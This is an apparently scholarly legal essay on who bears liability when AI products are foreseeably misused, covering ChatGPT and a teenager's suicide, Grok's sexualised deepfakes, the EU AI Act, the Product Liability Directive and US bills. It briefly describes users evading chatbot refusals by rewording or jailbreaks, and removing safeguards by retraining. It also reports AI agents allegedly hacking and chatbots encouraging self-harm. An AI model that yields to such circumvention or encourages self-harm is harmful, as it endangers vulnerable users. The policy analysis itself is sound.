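$$0.0015 \times 800{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}200{,}000 \text{ people a week}$$

OpenAI published the estimate six months after Adam died, so it doesn't prove what the company knew at the time, but it makes such conversations hard to call extraordinary. Use by teenagers without a parent's permission is at least as predictable, because a rule requiring permission won't keep them out if nobody checks.

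The terms might still serve as a warning, although they look weaker in that role than Tesla's manual did. Both are electronic documents that most customers never open, but Tesla's manual told owners what could happen to them. A rule against using a chatbot for self-harm is an instruction in Bloom's sense, because it doesn't tell the user or his parents how the product might fail. A warning would describe such failures, as OpenAI did in an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, which said that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

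Messages inside the conversation are a better comparison for OpenAI. Like Autopilot's chimes, a referral to a crisis line appears when the user needs it, not in a manual. Tesla lost despite the chimes because the plaintiffs could show that McGee had learned to get past them and that the company had let him.

OpenAI's best misuse argument is probably that the user allegedly evaded its safeguards. Deliberately defeating a safeguard goes further than ignoring a rule, and when drivers used Autopilot Buddy to fool Tesla's steering-wheel check, NHTSA targeted the device's seller rather than Tesla. Even then, a court would ask how easily the safeguard could be defeated. The maker should expect evasion if a teenager can get past a refusal by rewording a question, but it can much more plausibly say it did not foresee a method that takes weeks of expert effort.

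Comparative fault is awkward to apply in these cases. In *Benavides* the jury could put most of the blame on an adult driver who had hurt someone else. Here the alleged misuser is a child who died, and courts judge children by what is reasonable to expect at their age. OpenAI also has an argument that Tesla lacked, because American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an act that breaks the chain of causation, though with exceptions. The family would answer that the safeguards were meant to prevent this harm, much as Judge Selna said that theft was what an immobiliser guards against.

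### The states sue OpenAI

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press reported that month, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, and California has sued it separately over a break-in by its AI agents.

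A company has less room to blame the user when a state claims that it misled the public about safety. The main issue is what the company said and whether it was true, and the state does not have to show how far a person was responsible for their own death. Terms of use may even hurt the defendant. If a company advertises a product as safe for teenagers but its terms forbid the ways troubled teenagers predictably use it, the state can use the terms as evidence against the advertising. The state would still have to prove that the statements were misleading, which is harder for general assurances about safety than for specific claims.

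Florida has taken a different position on cars. In July 2026, a month after the state sued OpenAI, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the Eleventh Circuit to reverse the *Benavides* verdict and enter judgment for Tesla. Electrek reports that Alabama and Georgia joined his brief, which argues that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation. The two positions are compatible, since a state may think companies should answer to its own officials more than to juries. OpenAI could make the same argument about innovation. So far it has answered the states by saying it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with them on policies for the whole industry.

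## Sexualised images made with Grok

Regulators had to respond to the misuse of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, while it was still happening in public, whereas the plaintiffs who sued Tesla and OpenAI went to court after the harm had happened. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Musk's social network X could ask Grok to alter photos of real people. LexisNexis' *EU opens probe into Musk’s Grok over sexual AI deepfakes* (2026) quotes typical requests such as "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes". Some of the resulting images showed children.

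*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated this figure from a sample of Grok's output, so it is an estimate, not a minimum. Some of the images may also fall outside the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, which varies by country. In mid-January, Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported that people had allegedly used Grok to make "thousands" of sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Even that is far more than the handful of gross overloads the judges in *Wheels* were willing to ignore.

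### What xAI offered and what it changed

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said that xAI had developed a "spicy mode" for explicit content and used it in its marketing, according to Briefly's *California AG sends cease and desist to xAI over Grok's explicit deepfakes*. A company that offers explicit pictures alongside a photo-editing tool should expect some users to combine the two to undress strangers, even if it doesn't invite them to. General Motors similarly had to expect campers on its trucks after showing one in a brochure.

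Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. These numbers make it harder for xAI to claim that it had studied misuse carefully, as Tesla told NHTSA it had done with Autopilot. They don't prove that the safeguards were poor, because a small team can install a good filter.

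On 14 January, xAI said it had limited image editing for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026). San Jose Inside's *CA Orders Elon Musk’s AI Firm to Immediately Stop Sharing Sexual Deepfakes* reports that xAI also blocked some use of Grok by location. But Politico found that X's new measures did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026).

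The quick change suggests that a safer design was feasible all along, which matters under the risk-utility test. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later fix to prove that the original product was defective, but they may admit it if the maker denies that the fix was possible. The test also considers the safer design's drawbacks. Here the main one is that a filter blocks some harmless edits by mistake, because someone who wants to put herself in a different outfit may type nearly the same words as someone who wants to humiliate a classmate.

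### X blames its users

X initially held users responsible. In early January, its Safety account posted that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes this statement from the BBC.

Many of these users probably did break the law, but that doesn't determine whether xAI is liable. The Miami jury put most of the blame on George McGee and still held Tesla liable, and Judge Selna let the Kia suits proceed although thieves had committed the crimes. xAI is in a weaker position than either carmaker because its own software produced each picture on request. It also can't easily claim that requests made after the first few days were unforeseeable, since the results were appearing on its sister company's network.

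Vergnolle mentions an amended complaint that accuses xAI of failing to implement "industry-standard guardrails". This is in substance a design claim, with other companies' safeguards as the feasible alternative. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs could not identify a 2019 car that would have braked for the parked Tahoe. Plaintiffs suing xAI would have a stronger case on this point if they could show that rival image tools refused the same requests. xAI also faces accusations that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. If a plaintiff proved that, blaming users would be a much weaker defence, because part of the fault would lie in how xAI built the model. No court appears to have decided either allegation.

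### Three investigations under three laws

Regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California opened cases within two weeks of one another.

| | Ofcom | California attorney general | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 12 January 2026 | 14 January 2026 | 26 January 2026 |
| Law | Online Safety Act 2023 | State laws on public decency and sexual deepfakes | Digital Services Act |
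| Company | X | xAI | X |
| Main subject | Illegal content and risk assessment | Making and distributing illegal images | Risk assessment and safeguards |
| Latest known stage | Open, narrowed in October | Cease-and-desist letter of 16 January | Open |

California objected to the images themselves. CalMatters (2026) reports that Bonta's letter accused xAI of taking ordinary photos of clothed women and children and letting users undress them. He relied partly on a deepfake pornography law that had taken effect two weeks earlier. If xAI itself created the images, as this wording implies, the state does not have to consider whether the company should have foreseen what users would do.

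Bonta also demanded that xAI stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" the creation of such material. This wording treats the user as the main wrongdoer and xAI as a helper. A helper is usually liable only if it knew of the wrong, and foreseeability is not enough, but xAI could hardly deny knowledge after receiving the letter. The attorney general does not appear to have announced an outcome.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted the platform X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. The Online Safety Act requires a platform to assess the risk of illegal content and to manage the risk of its service being used for certain crimes, including intimate image abuse. In effect, the Act makes dealing with foreseeable deliberate misuse one of the company's duties. Ofcom therefore doesn't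 have to establish that X should have considered such crimes, only whether it assessed the risk properly and acted on what it found. Ofcom is also examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026).

On 3 February, Ofcom said that its investigation did not cover xAI, the company that built Grok, and that the Act limited its power over images created by standalone chatbots, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports. An image can therefore be X's responsibility under the Act if it spreads on the network, but no one's if a user makes it in a separate app and keeps it. Ofcom can examine how X handled the risk from Grok, but has much less power over Grok's design.

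Two weeks later, Ofcom announced what it called a behavioural audit of X and of Grok on X. Its researchers would use accounts and devices under Ofcom's control in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). NHTSA similarly tested Tesla's recall update at its own research centre instead of relying on the company's description.

In October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content and related complaints procedures (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had found that some accounts could reach age-restricted pornography without proving their age, but only under specific conditions that had little to do with the Grok reports. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom set aside the question of whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful content, without making a finding. Ofcom has not issued the provisional notice required before any penalty.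 The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases a court can order internet providers to block a site.

### Whether X assessed the risk at all

The European Commission's case comes closest to testing whether the company should have foreseen the misuse. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create, so a platform can break the law by failing to anticipate risks, regardless of what its users later do. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigation will examine whether X met this requirement when it brought Grok's functions onto its network in the EU. X also had to submit a special risk report before deploying any Grok function that could critically change the platform's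 risks, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026).

Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on X a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes from the legal and technical links between Grok and X that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess, though X could argue that it is a separate service. If she is right, X did worse than Tesla had by 2017, because Tesla could at least give NHTSA a list of the misuses its engineers had considered.

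The European Commission's preliminary findings against Meta indicate how it may reason about X. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the Commission faulted Meta for not sufficiently assessing "specific tactics repeatedly used by scammers" on Facebook and Instagram. It also said that Meta had failed to learn from experience, although the risk stayed much the same over four annual reports. So in the Commission's preliminary view, a crime by outsiders does not excuse a platform under this law. Meta can still reply before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

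The Meta case took about 32 months to reach preliminary findings. At the same pace, preliminary findings on Grok would arrive in the autumn of 2028. X changed the image feature in January 2026 under pressure from several authorities, but other companies still have no ruling on how much a platform must foresee.

### What the EU banned

Members of the European Parliament called for a ban on "nudification" tools within weeks of the first reports. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology policy, at first thought that existing laws were enough, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. Vergnolle still doubts that a new ban is better than enforcing the existing rules. She has a good case regarding X, but the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines, so it may not cover a standalone nudification app, as Tech Policy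 Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out.

The EU added the ban to its AI Act in July, and it took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers child sexual abuse material, as well as realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the two conditions under which a provider, the company that puts a system on the market, breaks the rule.

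A provider may not offer a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. This part bans nudification apps. Customers use these apps as the seller intends, so the ban does not concern misuse. Autopilot Buddy's customers also used the product as its seller intended.

A provider also may not offer a general tool if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This is in effect a foreseeable-misuse rule, and it applies even if the company never wanted anyone to make these images and even if its terms forbid them. The company has to ask what users will predictably try and whether its safeguards are good enough to stop them, which is close to what NHTSA asked about Autopilot in 2024.

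According to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, taking into account known and foreseeable misuse. Possible measures include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive accounts. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

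The provider of a general image editor has to plan for a user who is refused the request "remove her clothes" and gets the same picture by rewording it, because the rule includes foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards. If another user downloads a model's weights and spends a week retraining it on pornography, the original provider has a good defence, since the rule applies only where the images do not require "significant technical modification". The word "reproducible" similarly protects a company whose model produces one such image by a fluke. These limits serve much the same purpose as the line between ordinary and gross abuse in *Wheels*.

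An authority enforcing the ban can act without an injured plaintiff or a significant number of failures. By contrast, the new American and British rules described in *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) require the removal of such images within 48 hours, which helps only after someone has made them.

### Gaps in the ban

The ban would not cover all the pictures that caused the scandal. For adults, it excludes partly nude images that do not reveal intimate parts, so it would not cover many images made with the prompt "put her in a bikini". Images of children come under a separate legal definition. The ban also does not apply to images that Grok produced before December, though other laws may apply to them.

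Private users are also largely outside the ban on use. It covers only deployers who set out to make the forbidden material, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who digitally undresses a classmate in a photo at home may be committing a crime under national law, but under the Act responsibility falls mainly on the provider, which is almost the reverse of X's position in January.

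The outright ban is the easier part to understand but may be the harder part to enforce. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU after it took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Shultz and colleagues note that much of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which link a person's name and portrait or biography to a nudification tool. Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading.

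A company like xAI is easier to locate and fine, but it can dispute what "adequate" means. Under the recitals, corrective measures for models with published weights need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system. The recitals do not specify whether removing a filter from a downloaded copy, which may take little skill, counts as a significant modification. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

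## European Union law on foreseeable misuse of AI

The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes is one narrow rule in the AI Act, a 2024 law that requires companies to consider misuse before it causes harm. The new Product Liability Directive governs who pays when harm occurs. Both laws refer to foreseeable use but define it differently, and neither was written mainly for chatbots.

### Misuse of a system that has a purpose

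The AI Act (European Union, 2024) regulates AI systems largely according to their purpose. *Article 3*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" means using a system in a way that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

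A provider can't advertise a broad use and then disclaim it in the manual, because sales material counts. The definition also has no exception for crimes.

Foreseeable misuse matters most in Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. Hiring software is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Suppose a company sells a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and its manual tells recruiters to read every application before rejecting anyone. The provider first has to identify the risks of using the tool as intended, such as underrating people who took time off to raise children. It then has to estimate the risks under foreseeable misuse, most obviously by a busy recruiter who rejects everyone scoring below 60 without reading their applications.

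Say the tool wrongly scores 5% of 1,000 qualified applicants below 60, and a recruiter who reads the applications would rescue four out of five of them. The number of qualified people who lose their chance is then

$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 10 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1{,}000 \times 0.05 = 50$$

depending on whether the recruiter reads the applications. After the launch, the provider also has to study data from real use, which might show that most recruiters never open the low-scoring files.

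Article 9 lists remedies in the order safety engineers prefer. The provider should first remove the risk through design as far as is technically feasible, then control what remains, and inform or train its customers. It could hide the score until the recruiter has opened the application, or leave out the button for rejecting people in bulk. Both measures would be usage controls, like those NHTSA found inadequate in Autopilot.

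Article 9 is clearer about the duty to assess misuse than about the duty to reduce the risks found. Its step on adopting remedies refers only to the risks of intended use, while a later paragraph covers risks identified in any of the steps. The broader reading makes more sense, since there is little point in estimating a risk that nobody has to reduce, but a provider could argue that only the risks of intended use require remedies. One recital states that addressing foreseeable misuse should not require a provider to give its system extra training, though it encourages providers to consider this.

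Article 9 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards were late, and in July the European Union postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* confirms include employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A provider that launches a hiring tool before the deadline may keep selling it without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design, which gives providers an incentive to launch before then. Cars are mostly outside these rules because the Act leaves them to vehicle law.

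### When the purpose is almost anything

The definition of misuse does not work well for a general chatbot. Giving diet advice to a teenager is intended use if the provider describes the chatbot's purpose as helping with any lawful task, but misuse if the provider's terms forbid medical advice. Which one it is makes little practical difference, because Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk usually depends on its intended purpose too. The definition also covers only AI *systems*, the finished products that people use. General-purpose *models*, which companies build into those products, come under separate duties. The deepfake ban that followed the Grok scandal avoids the problem because it depends on which images a system will foreseeably produce, whatever its purpose.

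Responsibility can shift to a customer that uses a general chatbot for a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25, an employer that uses one to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the risk-management duty. So does a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. This makes some sense, because the employer knows what it is using the chatbot for and the developer may not. But the employer can't retrain the model and may know very little about how it fails.

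The July amendments require the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. A provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which a line in its terms of use can do. An employer that ignores this prohibition takes on the provider's duties without a right to the information it needs to carry them out.

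### Systemic risk

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, including the tasks they are meant for and any acceptable-use policy, and inform the companies that build on them, with exceptions for some open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either through their reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

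Here the developer has to foresee an effect, so the law doesn't need an intended purpose to compare it with. The duty is the same whether the harm would come from a terrorist, a careless customer or the model acting on its own. Recital 110 nevertheless lists "conditions of misuse" and the potential to remove safeguards among the factors that influence the risk.

The threshold is high. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of adjustable values in the model, *N*, by the number of word fragments in its training data, *D*:

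$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which is below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ for presuming systemic risk. A companion app built on that model could have millions of teenage users without anyone owing the additional duties for models with systemic risk, unless the Commission designated the model as one. The Commission can base that decision partly on the number of users.

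Article 55 requires developers above the threshold to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reports that by October the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by their AI agents.

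### What the Code of Practice asks about misuse

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to assess a systemic risk, which Article 55 does not. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a way to show compliance, though following it is not conclusive evidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

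A developer starts with a list of possible risks, drawing on incidents and near misses involving its own and similar models. The list always includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. The developer writes scenarios for each risk, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

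In a misuse scenario, someone with some training in biology might want help with a dangerous pathogen. Testers would try to get that help, first by asking plainly and then by using jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Under the Code, safeguards should withstand these attempts and retraining, given how the developer releases the model.

Samwald and colleagues also expect developers to keep checking after release whether their safeguards work. But under the Code, each developer sets its own limit for acceptable risk. A regulator can challenge a limit that is too high, but it has no common figure to cite.

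The safety chapter covers models, not the systems built from them, but developers still have to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software into which other companies may put the model. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that retrains someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the retraining takes more than a third of the computation used for the original. Even then, its duties cover only its own change. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation, so whoever does it will rarely have a provider's duties. The original developer has to allow for the possibility of such removal in its own assessment.

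### Paying for harm under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act gives victims no compensation, but they can seek it under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a law from 1985. The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which the EU corrected in May. A claimant must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

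The Directive counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the developer's servers. European claimants therefore avoid the argument in *Garcia* over whether a chatbot app is a product. But the Directive's recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. In a 2021 case under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing bad health advice, about how long to leave grated horseradish on the skin, did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that its model's advice is information too. The claimant would answer that the defect is in the software that generated the advice. European courts will have to draw a line much like the one between design and content that the judge drew in *Garcia*.

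### Which misuse counts

A product is defective under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The public-expectation standard resembles the American consumer-expectations test. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which, according to the recitals, includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances". One example is a machine operator who loses concentration, which fits the driver who looks away while Autopilot steers. Another is the foreseeable behaviour of groups such as children, which fits a teenager who uses a chatbot without a parent's permission.

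Adding warnings doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. If the Raine family's claim came under this law, OpenAI could still cite its terms of use as part of how it presented ChatGPT, but it couldn't use them to exclude liability.

The law is less clear about criminal misuse. Another recital describes foreseeable use as use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Read literally, this is narrower than the rule in *Lebouef* and would exclude both the drunk driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash and someone who uses a chatbot to plan a robbery. But recitals only guide the interpretation of a law, and the word "lawful" does not appear in the article that defines a defect.

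When a hacker attacks the product itself, the security weakness that made the attack possible may be a defect, and the maker then can't reduce its liability by blaming the hacker. Someone hurt in a hacked Jeep would have a good claim. A pedestrian hit by a stolen Kia would have a less certain one, because the court would first have to decide whether a car that is easy to steal is less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

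Once a claimant has proved a defect, other people's misuse doesn't reduce the compensation. A court may reduce it only for the fault of the injured person or someone for whom that person is responsible. Under these rules, Tesla would have had to compensate the victims in the Miami case for their whole loss and could have tried to recover the driver's share from him.

### Updates and proof

Makers could traditionally avoid liability by showing that a product became defective only after they sold it. The Directive removes this defence for software that the maker still controls, and a maker has control if it can supply updates. A chatbot developer can therefore be liable for an update that weakens the model's safeguards, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. A later, safer version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so a company has no reason to delay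 a fix for fear of creating evidence against itself. It is much harder to show that a developer controls a copy of its model that someone else has downloaded and altered.

The developer may also escape liability if, while it controlled the product, nobody could have discovered the defect even with the most advanced knowledge available. That would be hard to show for a well-known weakness, such as a chatbot whose safeguards become less reliable in a long conversation.

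Under the Directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of the maker's records. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, so a breach of the AI Act may help a claimant. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The maker can rebut each presumption.

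An injured person can claim from both the maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component, who could be a model developer. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. Where no safety law sets a different test, a change is substantial only if the original maker did not foresee the change in its risk assessment and the change increases or alters the risk. A developer that has predicted how others will retrain its model may therefore find it harder to pass responsibility to them.

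### What the Directive leaves out

The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property not used exclusively for work and to data not used for work at all. It does not cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss. A qualified applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool would therefore have no claim under the Directive, nor would a woman whose photo someone had digitally undressed, unless she suffered medically recognised psychological harm. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries the agent causes but not for money it loses. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, though a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

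National law may cover some of these losses, usually if the victim can prove fault. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. But the Act gives the rejected applicant no damages, and most of its duties for hiring tools do not yet apply.

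Protection also depends on where the victim lives, because each member state has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at the firm Reed Smith, counted three states that had done so: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany published its law on 27 October and that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. That makes at least four of the 27 states that have finished. In a state that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive directly against a company and has to argue from the older law.

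The national laws may also differ on proof. Under the Directive, a claimant must face "excessive" difficulty before a court eases the burden of proof. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from this test, and doubt that the Directive allows the change.

### One injury under both laws

Suppose that in February 2027 a German company launches a homework app for schoolchildren, built on another developer's model. The terms of use limit the app to schoolwork. A 14-year-old begins asking it about losing weight, and over several weeks it praises her for eating less. She ends up in hospital with an eating disorder.

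Her questions fit the AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse, but the definition gives her little protection. The Act's high-risk uses in education include admissions, grading and monitoring exams, so an app that only explains homework is probably not covered, even after December 2027. The Act also bans AI that exploits children's vulnerability and harmfully distorts their behaviour. A regulator might invoke that ban, but would have to show exploitation, not just weak safeguards. If the model is above the systemic-risk threshold, its developer may have to report the injury as a serious incident. One girl's illness is not a systemic risk, although a pattern of similar injuries across many apps could be.

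Under the Product Liability Directive she has a much better claim. The app is a product, her illness is a recognised kind of damage, and a company that sells to schoolchildren should expect them to ask about other things. The company could best reply that the advice was only information and that eating disorders have many causes. She could ask for the conversation logs and test results. If scientific complexity still made proof excessively difficult, she would need to show only that a defect probably existed and probably contributed to her illness.

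The model's developer would also be liable if the fault was in the model, for example if the model gave the same encouragement in every app that used it. The developer would have a defence if the app company had caused the problem by instructing the model to praise whatever a pupil said.

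## American bills and scholarly proposals for AI models

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's Product Liability Directive. An American claimant still has to argue that a chatbot is a product, as Megan Garcia did, and judges in different states may disagree. Two bills would settle the question.

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers in federal court. As of mid-2026, the tracking service BillTrack50 listed five sponsors and no action since the bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced.

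Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill for state legislatures. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published it in July 2026.

### What counts as a product

The Senate bill treats every AI system as a product, and defines "AI system" broadly enough to include a bank's credit-scoring software as well as a chatbot. The institute's bill covers only "frontier" models, which must work in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing death, serious injury or major disruption if nobody controlled them. A company also counts as a frontier developer if it has used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

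Under the institute's bill, product law would apply to a model even though it is intangible, and even if the developer sells access to it as a service. It would also cover harmful outputs, even if nobody foresaw the particular output. This would remove much of the distinction that the judge in *Garcia* drew between an app's design and the ideas in its conversations. A developer could still invoke the constitutional protection of speech, which a state law cannot override. The Senate bill's sponsors write in its findings that they regulate products "without implicating expressive speech", but they give judges no test for separating the two.

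### How a claimant would prove a defect

The Senate bill gives a claimant four grounds for suing: carelessness in designing the system, carelessness in warning about it, broken promises about the product, and strict liability for a system that was defective and "unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

A claimant alleging careless design must prove that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable", which the drafters did not define. They attached this requirement only to careless-design claims, so a claimant might avoid it by suing under strict liability. Developers would reply that the requirement also uses the words "unreasonably dangerous", which belong to the strict liability claim. A court would have to decide whether the requirement covers both claims.

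The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in a system, so a developer could not argue that a behaviour was outside the design just because nobody had planned it.

The institute's bill keeps each state's existing tests for a defect and adds three groups of factors for courts to weigh: human control over the model, safety and security measures, and testing before release. A control that people cannot realistically use would not protect the developer from liability. If an office worker must approve 500 of an AI agent's actions an hour, she has 7.2 seconds for each and will probably start clicking "approve" without reading, a weakness similar to Autopilot's.

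### Misuse and intended use

Neither bill excuses a developer merely because the user broke the law or the terms of use. Under the U.S. Senate bill, a deployer who "intentionally misuses" an AI system contrary to its intended use becomes liable as a developer for the resulting harm. The bill defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, even for personal purposes.

For example, a student might use a chatbot to write a false and damaging story about a classmate, although the chatbot's developer forbids this. The student could be liable for the damage to the classmate's reputation, and so could the developer if the chatbot was defective and the misuse was foreseeable. If a developer does not specify an intended use, the court infers one from how the developer distributed the system and to whom. Specifying a narrow purpose would expose more of a developer's customers to claims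 of misuse but would give the developer little protection, since it could still be liable for foreseeable misuse.

Tsalidis is more specific about safeguards. A court would consider whether the developer had documented foreseeable misuse and planned for it, and whether the model's refusals and filters were "reasonably robust against foreseeable circumvention". The listed methods of circumvention include jailbreaks and retraining a model to stop refusing. One successful jailbreak would not prove a defect, but the bill sets no failure rate at which safeguards become inadequate.

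### Who pays when someone else is at fault

Under the Senate bill, a clinic that licenses a medical chatbot would not be liable merely for using it. The court would dismiss the clinic from the case if the developer was present and solvent, unless the clinic had misused or substantially modified the chatbot. But if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the clinic could have to pay everything the developer would have owed. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, which would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

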